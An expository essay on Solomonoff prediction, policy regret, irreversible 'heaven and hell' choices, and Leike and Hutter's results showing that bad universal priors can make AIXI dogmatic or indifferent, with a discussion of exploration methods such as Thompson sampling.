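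Dai answered that choosing between A and B requires only a proof that one has the higher expected utility. He admitted that for some pairs neither proof would exist. Handling those would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which he didn't have. He later noticed a similar idea in the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai thought a machine should also look for changes that are only likely to be improvements, as people do.

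A commenter on *does solomonoff always win* proposed that if forecasts can use richer notation, the Solomonoff player should be able to use it too, by mixing all the consistent distributions that the notation can express. This mixture dominates each of them, so the one-line proof still works. But the player no longer uses the Solomonoff prior, which supports Dai's view that one should look for something better. The commenter didn't know what the ordinary player should do if it had to write its own uncomputable forecasts in finite notation.

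### Halting oracles and Chaitin's constant

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. Someone who had one could compute BB(n) by using it to find which n-state machines halt, then running those to the end. They could also compute Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program chosen by coin flips halts.

She finds each binary digit of the constant by asking the oracle one question. For the first digit, she writes a program that approximates the constant from below and halts if the estimate passes 1/2, and she asks whether it halts. If it does, the digit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For the second digit, she repeats the question with 3/4 if the first digit is 1 and with 1/4 if it is 0.

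A commenter on *does solomonoff always win* proposed these digits as the sequence for the first game. The person with the oracle predicts every digit and loses nothing. M treats the digits as random and loses about 1 bit per round, so it falls behind without limit.

M's forecasts might not converge to 50:50 on the digits of Chaitin's constant, although the commenter thought they would. Because the digits are Martin-Löf random, M's total loss stays within a constant of the fair coin's, but its forecasts in individual rounds may still stray from 50:50. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) shows that for some universal priors and some computable sources, M's forecasts fail to converge on a random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that no universal mixture converges on all random sequences. M can gain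 a little on the true source and lose it again infinitely often, as long as its lead stays within fixed limits.

### Could the Solomonoff player learn to use an oracle?

The contest over Chaitin's constant gives one player an oracle that the other doesn't have. The commenter who proposed it admitted that it wasn't completely convincing, because the Solomonoff player might do better if the oracle were a natural part of the environment. Another commenter asked whether the prior already includes a program that queries the oracle for the digits. It doesn't, because the mixture contains only ordinary programs, which can use the oracle's answers only if those answers appear in the data.

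If the oracle's answers appear in the sequence, the Solomonoff player can learn to use them. Suppose the odd-numbered bits are the oracle's answers to the questions above, and each even-numbered bit repeats the digit that the answer reveals. A short program can copy each answer into its next forecast, so by the bound from the first game, M learns to predict the even-numbered bits from the answers.

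A commenter on *does solomonoff always win* pointed out that none of the three games lets the player interact with the universe, so they don't show whether the player would make good use of an oracle that waits for questions. Dai had considered something similar in May 2009. A Bayesian isn't supposed to change her prior, but she might build a device that can do more than any computer, and together they might behave like a reasoner with an uncomputable prior.

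Even a person might not be able to tell that a device was an oracle. Yudkowsky argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* that if a light in the sky flashed the answers to halting problems, nobody could learn this by watching it. To gain new mathematical ability from the light, one would have to be "born with faith in this fact". One can confirm an answer of "halts" by running the program, but no finite run confirms "never halts". A fake oracle could run each program for 10^100 steps and answer "never halts" if the program was still running. It would pass any test in which people ran the programs themselves, because they could not run them for that long.

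Demski wanted a prior that could explicitly recognise an oracle, given enough evidence. A person might do this by putting the hypothesis "this device is always right" into words and giving it some probability. M can't do the same, because its mixture includes programs that use the oracle's answers to predict other data, but none that correctly predicts the answers to every possible question. In the 2010 post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai argued more generally that an agent built on this kind of universal prior could never realise that the prior was wrong.

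In the discussion of that post, Yudkowsky found it potentially convincing that in a universe with uncomputable features, a reasoner that represented the world in logic might make better decisions than one that represented it as programs. The reasoner would need a utility function that applied to the world as described in logic, and it would have to be able to prove that one choice had a higher expected utility than another. But Yudkowsky didn't think it would predict its observations any better. Dai disagreed, because he saw no reason to forbid predictions in symbolic form.

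## One irreversible choice: the game in which a lucky player beats any prior

Christiano's guarantee for multiplicative weights covers games in which each payoff depends only on the move in that round. In the comments on *does solomonoff always win*, cousin_it replied with a game that breaks this condition. Every player of this game can fall behind without limit, whatever her prior and however she randomises. The environment in which this happens is about as simple as possible.

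In the first round, the player picks a number x, either +1 or −1. The environment contains a number y, also +1 or −1, which she can't see. Every later round pays her x·y dollars, so she gains a dollar per round forever if the numbers match and loses one if they don't. She can work out y from the first payoff, but by then she can't change x. Her first move is an irreversible choice, meaning it fixes which payoffs are available in all later rounds.

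### The proof

The player sees nothing that depends on y before she chooses. Her prior, her computing power and her source of randomness therefore affect the result only through one number, the probability p that she picks +1. Her expected payoff in each later round is

p·y + (1 − p)·(−y) = (2p − 1)·y

If p is 1/2 or more, we choose the environment where y is −1. If p is less than 1/2, we choose the one where y is +1. Either way, she expects −|2p − 1| dollars per round, which is never above zero. A player who always picks the right number in that environment earns $1 per round, so the expected gap between them grows by at least $1 every round.

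For example, a player with p = 0.7 does badly if y is −1. After 1,000 paying rounds she expects a total of −$400, while the player who always picks −1 has $1,000. The −$400 is an average over a 70% chance of losing $1,000 and a 30% chance of winning $1,000. Other players do as follows:

| Chance of picking +1 | Bad environment | Expected total after 1,000 paying rounds | Total of the player who picked y | Gap |
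|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | y = −1 | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 70% | y = −1 | −$400 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| 50% | either | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | y = +1 | −$600 | $1,000 | $1,600 |

The Solomonoff player never randomises, so its p is 0 or 1 and it can fall behind by two dollars per round. Flipping a fair coin gives the best guarantee, a gap of one dollar per round, but that still fails the weakest of the three standards, which requires regret per round to shrink toward zero. cousin_it concluded that when earlier moves can affect later payoffs, no predictor can win every game up to an additive or multiplicative constant, even if each round's payoff is limited.

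The theorem shows that every player has a bad environment, though not necessarily the same one. The player who always picks −1 does perfectly when y is −1 and loses a dollar per round when y is +1. Every player's expected payoffs in the two environments add up to zero, so all players have the same average over the pair.

### Neither a hostile mind nor an uncomputable sequence

In the proof, y may depend on p, which describes the player's method, but not on the result of her random draw, even though cousin_it describes the universe as choosing y after the player has chosen x. If the environment always set y to the opposite of x, every player would lose a dollar per round, including the two who never vary their choice, and no player would get ahead of another.

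Strictly speaking, y doesn't have to depend on the player. There are two possible environments, and she does badly in at least one of them. Similarly, someone who has to open one of two unmarked doors can open the wrong one even if no enemy arranged it.

Both environments are also trivial to compute, so a universal prior over environments gives each a substantial weight. Perhaps no program can work out which one is bad for the Solomonoff player, but the bad environment is still a very short program. In the bit-guessing game, by contrast, the Solomonoff player could lose without limit only on a sequence that no program can print.

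In the 2009 argument, Yudkowsky told Dai that in environments that weren't "devilish", a proof that limits forecasting errors should generally carry over to decisions. It doesn't carry over in this game. Suppose a player gives each value of y a probability of 1/2 and forecasts every payoff before it arrives. She loses 1 bit on the first forecast and nothing on the rest, because she knows y by then. But her loss from the decision has no limit. Yudkowsky did write "generally", so he could still reply that choices like this are rare.

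### A lock with k binary choices

With two options, a player who flips a coin is right half the time. Her chances are much worse with a longer code. Suppose she enters one binary digit in each of the first k rounds and receives no payoff or feedback during them. Every later round pays a dollar if the digits match the environment's code, and nothing otherwise.

The player learns nothing while she is entering a code, so the probability that she enters any particular code doesn't depend on which code is right. There are 2^k codes and their probabilities add up to one, so at least one code has probability 2^−k or less. If that code is the right one, she opens the lock with probability at most 2^−k, while a player whose program happens to contain the code opens it every time.

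For k = 20, there are 1,048,576 codes, so her chance is at most about one in a million. Over 1,000 paying rounds, the player with the code earns $1,000, while she expects at most about a tenth of a cent. At most 100 codes can have a probability of 1% or more, so if the right code is any of the other 1,048,476, she fails more than 99% of the time.

A preference for simplicity changes which locks a player can open. The Solomonoff player might enter twenty 0s, for instance, which would open only the lock with that code. A player who picks codes at random, with more weight on simple ones, is more likely to open that lock and less likely to open most others than if she weighted all codes equally.

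The same 20 bits would matter much less in the forecasting game, where a rival with a particular 20-bit string built into its program can get at most about 20 bits ahead of the Solomonoff player. In the lock game, those 20 bits determine every later payoff.

A long code isn't enough to cause this, though. If the lock allowed further attempts, the player could try every code, which would take at most 20,971,520 rounds. From then on she would earn as much as the player who knew the code. She could be almost $21 million behind, but the gap would stop growing, so she would meet even the additive standard.

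### What the pick-one-strategy guarantee is worth

cousin_it's other theorem, about a player who picks one strategy at random and keeps it, does apply to the lock, because totals there never go below zero.

But her chances of picking the strategies that open the different locks can't add up to more than one. For a typical 20-digit code, her chance of picking the right one is about one in a million or less, so the theorem guarantees her an expected total of only about a tenth of a cent for every $1,000 that the rival earns.

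Whether the theorem applies also depends on where zero is on the scale of payoffs. In the original game, totals can be negative, and the player with p = 0.7 expects −$400 when her rival has $1,000, so her expected total isn't a positive fraction of her rival's. If we add a dollar to every payoff, a match pays $2 and a mismatch pays nothing. She then expects $600 when her rival has $2,000, which is the 30% the theorem guarantees. Her choice is the same in both versions, and so is the $1,400 gap.

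cousin_it noted that the money game also has a kind of memory, because nobody can bet more than she has won so far. The Solomonoff player is nevertheless safe there, because part of its first dollar really does go through the rival's whole history. A player at the lock can't enter a millionth of each code.

### Policy regret

In cousin_it's game, all advice earns the same from the second round on, because x is already fixed. "Always +1" and "always −1" therefore look equally good to a player who uses multiplicative weights, even though one of them would have earned her a dollar per round if she had followed it from the start. Switching to a rival's strategy later can't earn her what the rival earned.

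Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that the standard definition of regret in online learning misses exactly this. Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t, between 0 and 1, which may depend on every move so far. If the player's moves are X_1, X_2 and so on, two ways of comparing her with a rival who always plays y are:

standard regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

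policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Here E means the expected value, and min_y picks the best y. In the first formula, the rival plays y in each round after the player's own past moves. In the second, the rival plays y from the beginning, so its losses depend on its own past moves. The two formulas give the same value when losses depend only on the current move, as in the bit-guessing game. When they differ, only policy regret compares the player with how a rival would actually have done.

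Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can keep its standard regret low by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose some action always leads to a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the player does then. If she keeps playing it, her standard regret hardly grows, because the comparison gives every alternative the same losses.

They then prove that no player can keep policy regret small against every environment that reacts to her moves, using essentially cousin_it's game:

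1. Take any action y that the player might choose in the first round, and let p be the probability that she chooses it.
2. The first round costs nothing. After that, every round costs 1 if her first move was y and 0 if it was anything else.
3. After T rounds she expects to have lost about pT. A player who always chose some other action would have lost nothing.

Her policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T, but her standard regret is zero because no later move makes any difference. With two actions, one has a probability of at least 1/2, so her policy regret is at least about T/2. In cousin_it's game, a wrong round pays $2 less than a right one, so the gap is at least a dollar per round.

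Arora and colleagues also describe an environment that produces this result without a permanent mistake. It defeats EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for players who see only the payoff of the action they chose. The environment runs a copy of EXP3 on the player's past actions and losses, and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that the copy gives it. If the player is using EXP3, the probabilities even out, and with two actions she loses about half a point per round. If she always chose the same action, the copy would give that action less and less probability, and her average loss would shrink toward zero.

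*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a player with low policy regret must also have low standard regret. A simple example shows that she need not. Suppose she and a partner each choose whether to cooperate in every round. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that one gets nothing and the other gets $5. The partner cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move.

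If she always cooperates, she gets $3,000 in 1,000 rounds. If she never cooperated, she would get $5 once and then $1 per round, for a total of $1,004. Her policy regret against the two constant strategies is therefore zero. But in any single round she could have gotten $2 more by not cooperating, so her standard regret is $2,000, even though a player who tried to reduce it would end up poorer.

### When the environment forgets

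Policy regret can still be small if old moves stop affecting the loss. Arora and colleagues call an environment m-memory-bounded if each loss depends only on the current move and the previous m. For example, an environment that adds a loss whenever the player switches actions is 1-memory-bounded.

Their method divides the game into blocks of τ rounds. A standard algorithm chooses one action for each block, the player repeats it for the whole block, and the algorithm then learns only the average loss. If the block is longer than m, only its first m rounds can depend on moves from earlier blocks. For an algorithm with a standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

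τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, multiplied by τ because each of its decisions lasts τ rounds. The second allows for the m rounds at the start of each block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second.

With two actions and a memory of one move, the bound that Arora and colleagues give for EXP3 implies a best block length of about 74 for a million rounds. The policy regret is then at most about 40,400, or 4% of the rounds. For a billion rounds, the best block length is about 744, and the regret is at most about 0.4% of the rounds. So the player meets the weakest standard, although her regret grows like T^(2/3) rather than like √T, as it would in a game without memory.

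In the irreversible game, the effect of the first move never ends, so no block of rounds is long enough to outlast it. If the effect ended after 100 rounds and the player could choose again, she would make at most one mistake. With that mistake she would lose $100 instead of winning $100, and she would pick the right number from then on.

### Heaven, hell and learnable classes

Learning theorists often describe the irreversible choice as one between heaven and hell. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this choice to show that some sets of environments are impossible to learn. In one environment, a certain first move leads to heaven, where every later loss is as small as possible, and any other move leads to hell, where every later loss is as large as possible. In a second environment, heaven and hell are swapped.

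The post defines what it means to learn such a set using a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which gives later losses less weight. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the player. Her regret in an environment is her expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any policy could achieve there. A set of environments, called a hypothesis class, is learnable if there are policies, one for each γ, whose regret in every environment in the class shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. A patient enough player can then explore first and use what she has learned later, with little regret.

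The heaven and hell environments fail this test. We scale the losses so that a lifetime in heaven has loss 0 and a lifetime in hell has loss 1. If, with probability p, the player makes the move that leads to heaven in the first environment, her regret is 1 − p there and p in the other environment. The two regrets add up to 1 however patient she is, so at least one is always 1/2 or more. Any class that contains both environments is therefore unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments.

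Learnability is a property of a class of environments. Either environment alone forms a learnable class, since a player with only one hypothesis can make the right move. Some much larger classes are learnable too. A bandit is an environment in which each observation depends only on the current action and chance. A player can learn any class of bandits by mostly choosing the action that has worked best so far and trying the others less and less often.

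A wider learnable class is the environments with a finite number of hidden states in which the player can get from any state to any other, so she can always get back, even after a serious mistake. According to Arora and colleagues, Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter proved in 2008 that environments allowing rapid recovery from mistakes are learnable in the long run.

The prior matters much less in such cases. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that if a class of environments is learnable and countable, a player who makes the best choices under her prior will learn it, as long as the prior gives every environment in the class some weight. Two players with very different priors of this kind will therefore both have regret that approaches zero as they become more patient. In the heaven-and-hell class, however, each player's prior determines her first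 move and everything that follows.

This result protects the player only if the true environment is in the class. In an example from the same post, a player chooses each round between two actions, one of which gives less immediate reward. Neither action affects what she observes. Her observations happen to spell out a promise in Morse code that a long reward will follow if she keeps taking the less rewarding action until a certain round. The promised reward doesn't come, and a new message gives a later date. With a suitable prior, she believes each new message and wastes a substantial part of her life, even though none of her hypotheses includes a permanent mistake.

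### Exploring when some mistakes are permanent

The post defines a trap as an action with irrevocable consequences. It says learning theory has no good account of what a player should do when there may be traps, and calls this "a big open question" because the real world is full of them, especially fatal ones.

One response is to ask only that the player eventually does as well as possible from wherever she has ended up, which learning theorists call asymptotic optimality. Like standard regret, it ignores permanent damage because a player in hell is already doing as well as she can. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent has to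 keep trying unfamiliar things to be sure that it isn't missing something better, and eventually one of them does permanent harm.

The learning theorist Vanessa Kosoy has looked for assumptions under which a player can avoid traps. In an online discussion, Kosoy considered a panel with two buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. A learnable class of environments has to exclude at least one of the two arrangements, and there is no obvious reason to choose one over the other. Kosoy also pointed out that whether the panel counts as a trap depends on how one describes it. If a fair coin inside the panel decides which button is which, there is only one environment, so every player has the same chance of going to hell and none has any regret.

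Kosoy's main suggestion was that the world may have layers that a player can explore in order. A weak learner has only a small chance of falling into a trap in each round, and it stops before those chances add up to much. A stronger learner then takes over with all the first one's observations, which make it safe enough to explore further, and so on. Kosoy's example was the sequence from evolution to humanity to individual people.

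A variant of cousin_it's game shows how much early information could help. Suppose the player first sees a sign that points to the right number 90% of the time. If she follows it, she expects to earn $0.80 per round, which leaves her an average of $200 behind the lucky player after 1,000 rounds. No strategy based on one sign can guarantee a smaller expected gap in both environments. But if she can wait nine rounds without pay, see an independent sign in each, and then follow the majority, she makes the wrong choice less than once in 1,000 games. Her expected gap after 1,000 rounds, including the nine she waited, falls to about $11.

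The other participant doubted that the actual world provides enough signs. Most species have gone extinct, and people couldn't have learned to avoid nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy replied that a learner needn't start a war to find out that war is bad, if it can work that out from what it already knows. The other participant then imagined a learner that gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial because it would eliminate other destructive technologies. If the learner used a common method called posterior sampling, it would repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act as if it were true. It would then have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it picked.

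Kosoy thought that a suitable learner would first reduce its belief in hypotheses under which its own policy did badly, and proposed an equation for an "optimistic" prior. The equation multiplies each environment's original weight by e^(−β × regret). The regret is that of a player who already uses the optimistic prior, and β sets how optimistic she is. Environments in which she would make terrible mistakes therefore get less weight.

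On the two-button panel, this makes the player confident without telling her which button to press. Let heaven be worth 1 and hell 0, start with equal weights, and set β to 5. If she favours the left button, she has no regret when heaven is on the left and a regret of 1 when it is on the right. The weights are then in the ratio 1 to e^−5, so she is 99.3% sure that heaven is on the left, which is consistent with favouring that button. But the same calculation works equally well for the right button. (This leaves out the small random errors that Kosoy's version builds in.)

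The critic objected that such a prior assumes the world is kind to the player "in a magical fashion", and preferred to list specific features of the world that make traps easier to avoid. Physical laws are the same everywhere, and most effects of an action stay local and fade. People can also study a small system, such as a city, to learn about a larger one, such as a nation. Kosoy agreed that these were reasonable starting points and summarized several of them as the assumption that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody disturbs it too much.

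## How a universal prior can stop AIXI from learning

A universal prior depends on the universal machine that defines it, so two players with universal priors can start with different beliefs. In the forecasting game, neither can fall more than a constant behind the other. But when a player's actions determine what she observes, one machine can give her a lucky prior, while another can give her a prior that keeps her from ever discovering she was wrong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI.

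### AIXI's rule

In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. After a history h, it chooses

next action = argmax_a V*_ξ(ha)

Here ξ = Σ w_ν ν is a mixture of all environments that a program can approximate from below, with more weight on the simpler ones. V*_ξ(ha) is the future reward that AIXI expects under ξ if it takes action a after history h and makes the best choices from then on. Later rewards count for less, and the total is rescaled so that a steady reward of 0.5 per round has a value of 0.5.

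*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this rule is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how good the prior is.

### Why the machine matters more for actions

Theorists have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes, because in sequence prediction it changes the bound on total error by only a constant. A bad machine may cause bad forecasts at first, but the next bit arrives regardless of the forecast, and each bad forecast reduces the weight of the hypotheses behind it.

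The constant can still be large for a predictor that only approximates the ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's mixture and tested under another machine's prior. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the bound multiplies the predictor's approximation error by about 4^c, or roughly a million when c = 10. The factor doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

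An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. As Leike and Hutter point out, AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn converges to the truth. But its estimates for actions it avoids may never improve.

Suppose AIXI can stay put, which pays 0.5 per round, or press a button. The button leads either to hell, where every later reward is 0, or to heaven, where every later reward is 1. AIXI assigns hell a probability of 0.9 and heaven 0.1. Pressing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per round, so AIXI stays put. Both hypotheses predict the 0.5 it receives for staying, so its probabilities remain the same no matter how many rounds it plays.

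If the button really leads to heaven, an agent with the opposite beliefs presses it at once and is 500 points ahead of the cautious agent after 1,000 rounds. The cautious agent has made no forecasting errors from which it could have learned that its beliefs were wrong.

AIXI doesn't press the button because hell is permanent. If a bad press lost it only one round's reward, pressing would mean risking a single loss of 0.5 for a 10% chance of gaining 0.5 in every remaining round. Without discounting, AIXI would then press the button if it had more than nine rounds left.

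### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior works only on an agent with a finite lifetime of m rounds. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. Leike and Hutter build a new machine that treats the first m bits of each program as a key. The new machine flips the agent's kth action if the kth bit of the key is 1, then passes the result to U. If the agent plays 101 and the key is 011, U receives 110.

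Under the prior, the bits of the key are independent fair coin flips, so U receives every sequence of m actions with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Inferring one bit of the key doesn't help the agent predict the next. The agent expects the same rewards from every policy, so its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it stops scrambling the actions after m rounds, so it doesn't have the same effect on an agent that lives longer. Leike and Hutter compare this to how prediction bounds are weak in games that are short relative to the program that generates the sequence.

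### The dogmatic prior

The second construction has no time limit. It makes AIXI follow a policy that someone else chose. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

The theorem holds for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0. For each choice of these, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one if the agent has followed π so far and the expected future reward from continuing to follow π is above ε under ξ.

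The proof has four steps:

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, every reward is 0. Since π is computable, ν is one of the environments that a program can approximate from below.
2. Let ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment in ξ still has some weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is universal.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions. Updating therefore never changes their shares of the agent's belief, which are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
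4. Following π is worth more than ε. Leaving it is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε = 1/9, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the button example. AIXI will then follow π as long as it expects more than 1/9 per round from doing so.

A forecaster using ξ′ would be hard to tell from one using the original prior, ξ. Since ξ′ gives every string of observations at least 1/18 of the probability that ξ gives it, switching to ξ′ can add at most log₂ 18, about 4.2 bits, to the forecaster's total loss. But the same switch can leave an agent getting 0.5 per round forever when 1 was available.

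In the bit-guessing game, AIXI can do much worse than the Solomonoff player. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and π is right on every third bit. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than flipping a coin. On a computable sequence, the Solomonoff player makes only finitely many mistakes. AIXI does worse because it plans ahead, and its prior leads it to expect hell (zero reward forever) if it guesses differently from π. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that cares only about the current round succeeds at prediction, because it ignores future punishments.

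The same prior can keep AIXI playing a poor slot machine or going in a loop, as long as the expected reward stays above ε. For any computable policy and any margin, however small, some version of AIXI earns within that margin of what the policy earns in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

Stuart Armstrong discussed the paper in a LessWrong post, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*. A commenter there suggested an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid" because its prior leads it to expect hell if it prints anything else. If its operators gave it zero reward for long enough, its expected reward would fall below ε and it would try something else. But with a small enough ε, an occasional reward caused by a stray cosmic ray might keep it printing the same thing.

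Another commenter doubted that the agent in Armstrong's example was being stupid, since it might be too dangerous to test whether one is in heaven or hell. This fairly describes what AIXI should do given its beliefs, but nothing in the agent's experience supported its belief that hell was likely. Armstrong replied that the choice of programming language can make hell as probable as one likes, even in a world as complicated as ours.

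AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI with limits on time and memory, can fail in another way. It follows the policy for which it can prove the best guarantee. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a "Gödel prior" under which AIXItl's proof system can establish facts about the outcomes of only finitely many computations, so AIXItl never acts.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

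Leike and Hutter cite a proof by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau that AIXI isn't even asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In some of them, the gap between its expected future reward and the best still available to it doesn't shrink to zero. They attribute this to a lack of exploration. A discounting agent has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and it may never gather the evidence that would correct that prior.

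Lattimore and Hutter (2011) showed in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic agent can achieve the strong form of asymptotic optimality. Two environments illustrate the difficulty. In the first, staying put gives a reward of 0.5 and searching gives 0. The second is the same until round n, after which searching gives 1.

Suppose a deterministic agent is in the first environment, with a fixed discount rate. If it searches infinitely often, it loses reward each time, and the loss doesn't shrink. If it stops searching after some round, we choose a second environment in which n is later than that round. The agent acts there exactly as it did in the first, so it earns 0.5 per round forever when it could earn 1. The second environment is computable because its program only has to contain the number n.

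An agent can avoid both problems by randomising. If it searches with probability 1/t in round t, the expected loss from searching shrinks to zero, but it still searches infinitely often and eventually finds the reward.

Orseau's result shows that AIXI also fails a weaker standard, under which the gap only has to shrink to zero on average over time. Bayesian agents do better if their prior covers only environments in which they can always return to any state. Leike and Hutter note that such an agent becomes optimal if it also looks further and further ahead as time passes.

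Another defence of AIXI was that it has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its expected reward under a universal mixture:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν^π

Here V_ν^π is the value of policy π in environment ν. AIXI maximises this sum, and so gets the top score, only if the test uses the same machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

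They also keep AIXI the same and change the test. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This is cousin_it's irreversible choice used as an intelligence test. On a suitable machine, even a policy that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

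Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property doesn't set AIXI apart.

To see why, suppose that a policy σ did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. We can build an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π beats σ, which contradicts the assumption. The environment's program only has to store a finite history and one action, so it exists even if π is uncomputable. Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomise.

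In his thesis, Leike compares eight notions of optimality and finds that only asymptotic optimality is objective, non-trivial and achievable for agents in general environments. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so it is optimal only relative to a prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

### Making the agent explore

The obvious remedy is to make the agent take actions that it avoids because of its prior. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to produce varied outputs. In the button example, if the belief in hell is false, one forced press would refute it.

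The objection was that nobody would know when the agent had explored enough. Its prior might favour a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no safe training phase would refute that.

Exploration can instead be part of the agent's own policy. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. It meets the weaker, averaged standard whichever universal machine defines its prior. But Leike and Hutter warn that it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

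Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, which came up in the debate over Kosoy's proposals, is another way to explore. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, acts on it for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the agent's expected shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment to which its prior gives some weight, if the class of environments is countable.

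In the button example, the Thompson sampler starts with a 0.9 belief in hell and draws every ten rounds. Each draw has a 10% chance of picking heaven, in which case the agent presses the button, so it has a 99% chance of pressing it within 44 draws. The table compares expected totals after 1,000 rounds. The last agent in the table stays put, except that it takes a random action 2% of the time, so it has a 1% chance of pressing the button in each round.

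| Agent | Total if the button leads to heaven | Total if the button leads to hell |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a 0.9 belief in hell | 500 | 500 |
| AIXI with a 0.9 belief in heaven | 1,000 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 955 | 45 |
| 2% random actions | 950 | 50 |

Both explorers earn nearly the same reward as the optimist, whether the button leads to heaven or to hell. They count as asymptotically optimal even in hell. Exploration therefore removes the dependence on the prior only by making the agent eventually press every such button. Leike and colleagues can guarantee that regret per round shrinks to zero only if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, an assumption they call unavoidable.

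The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the agent can take to learn. With a dogmatic prior and ε = 10^−6, only about one draw in a million would come from the part of the prior that doesn't predict hell, so the agent might follow the dogma for a very long time.

Later work has extended this approach but does not fix the original rule. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) applies the Thompson sampling result to groups of agents. Even if the agents don't know the rules of the game, their play approaches an equilibrium in which none of them could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the agents' hypotheses include the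 true universe, their predictions converge to the truth, and each agent ends up playing close to a best response to its own beliefs.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, get a guarantee much like Thompson sampling's from constant random exploration. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total future reward that would follow each action, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes acts at random. For any ε > 0, they can set it up so that its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε. The proof assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the true distribution of its future rewards. Kim and Lee also prove a version of the result for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour, without some strong assumptions that an earlier proof needed.

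### Choosing a better machine

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one participant argued that exploration for its own sake was the wrong goal. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the data so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment should depend on how probable the first theory is. An agent with a good prior would already explore the right amount, and a fixed minimum rate of exploration would make it take risks it shouldn't. Armstrong thought that an agent somewhere between AIXI and a relentless explorer might be needed.

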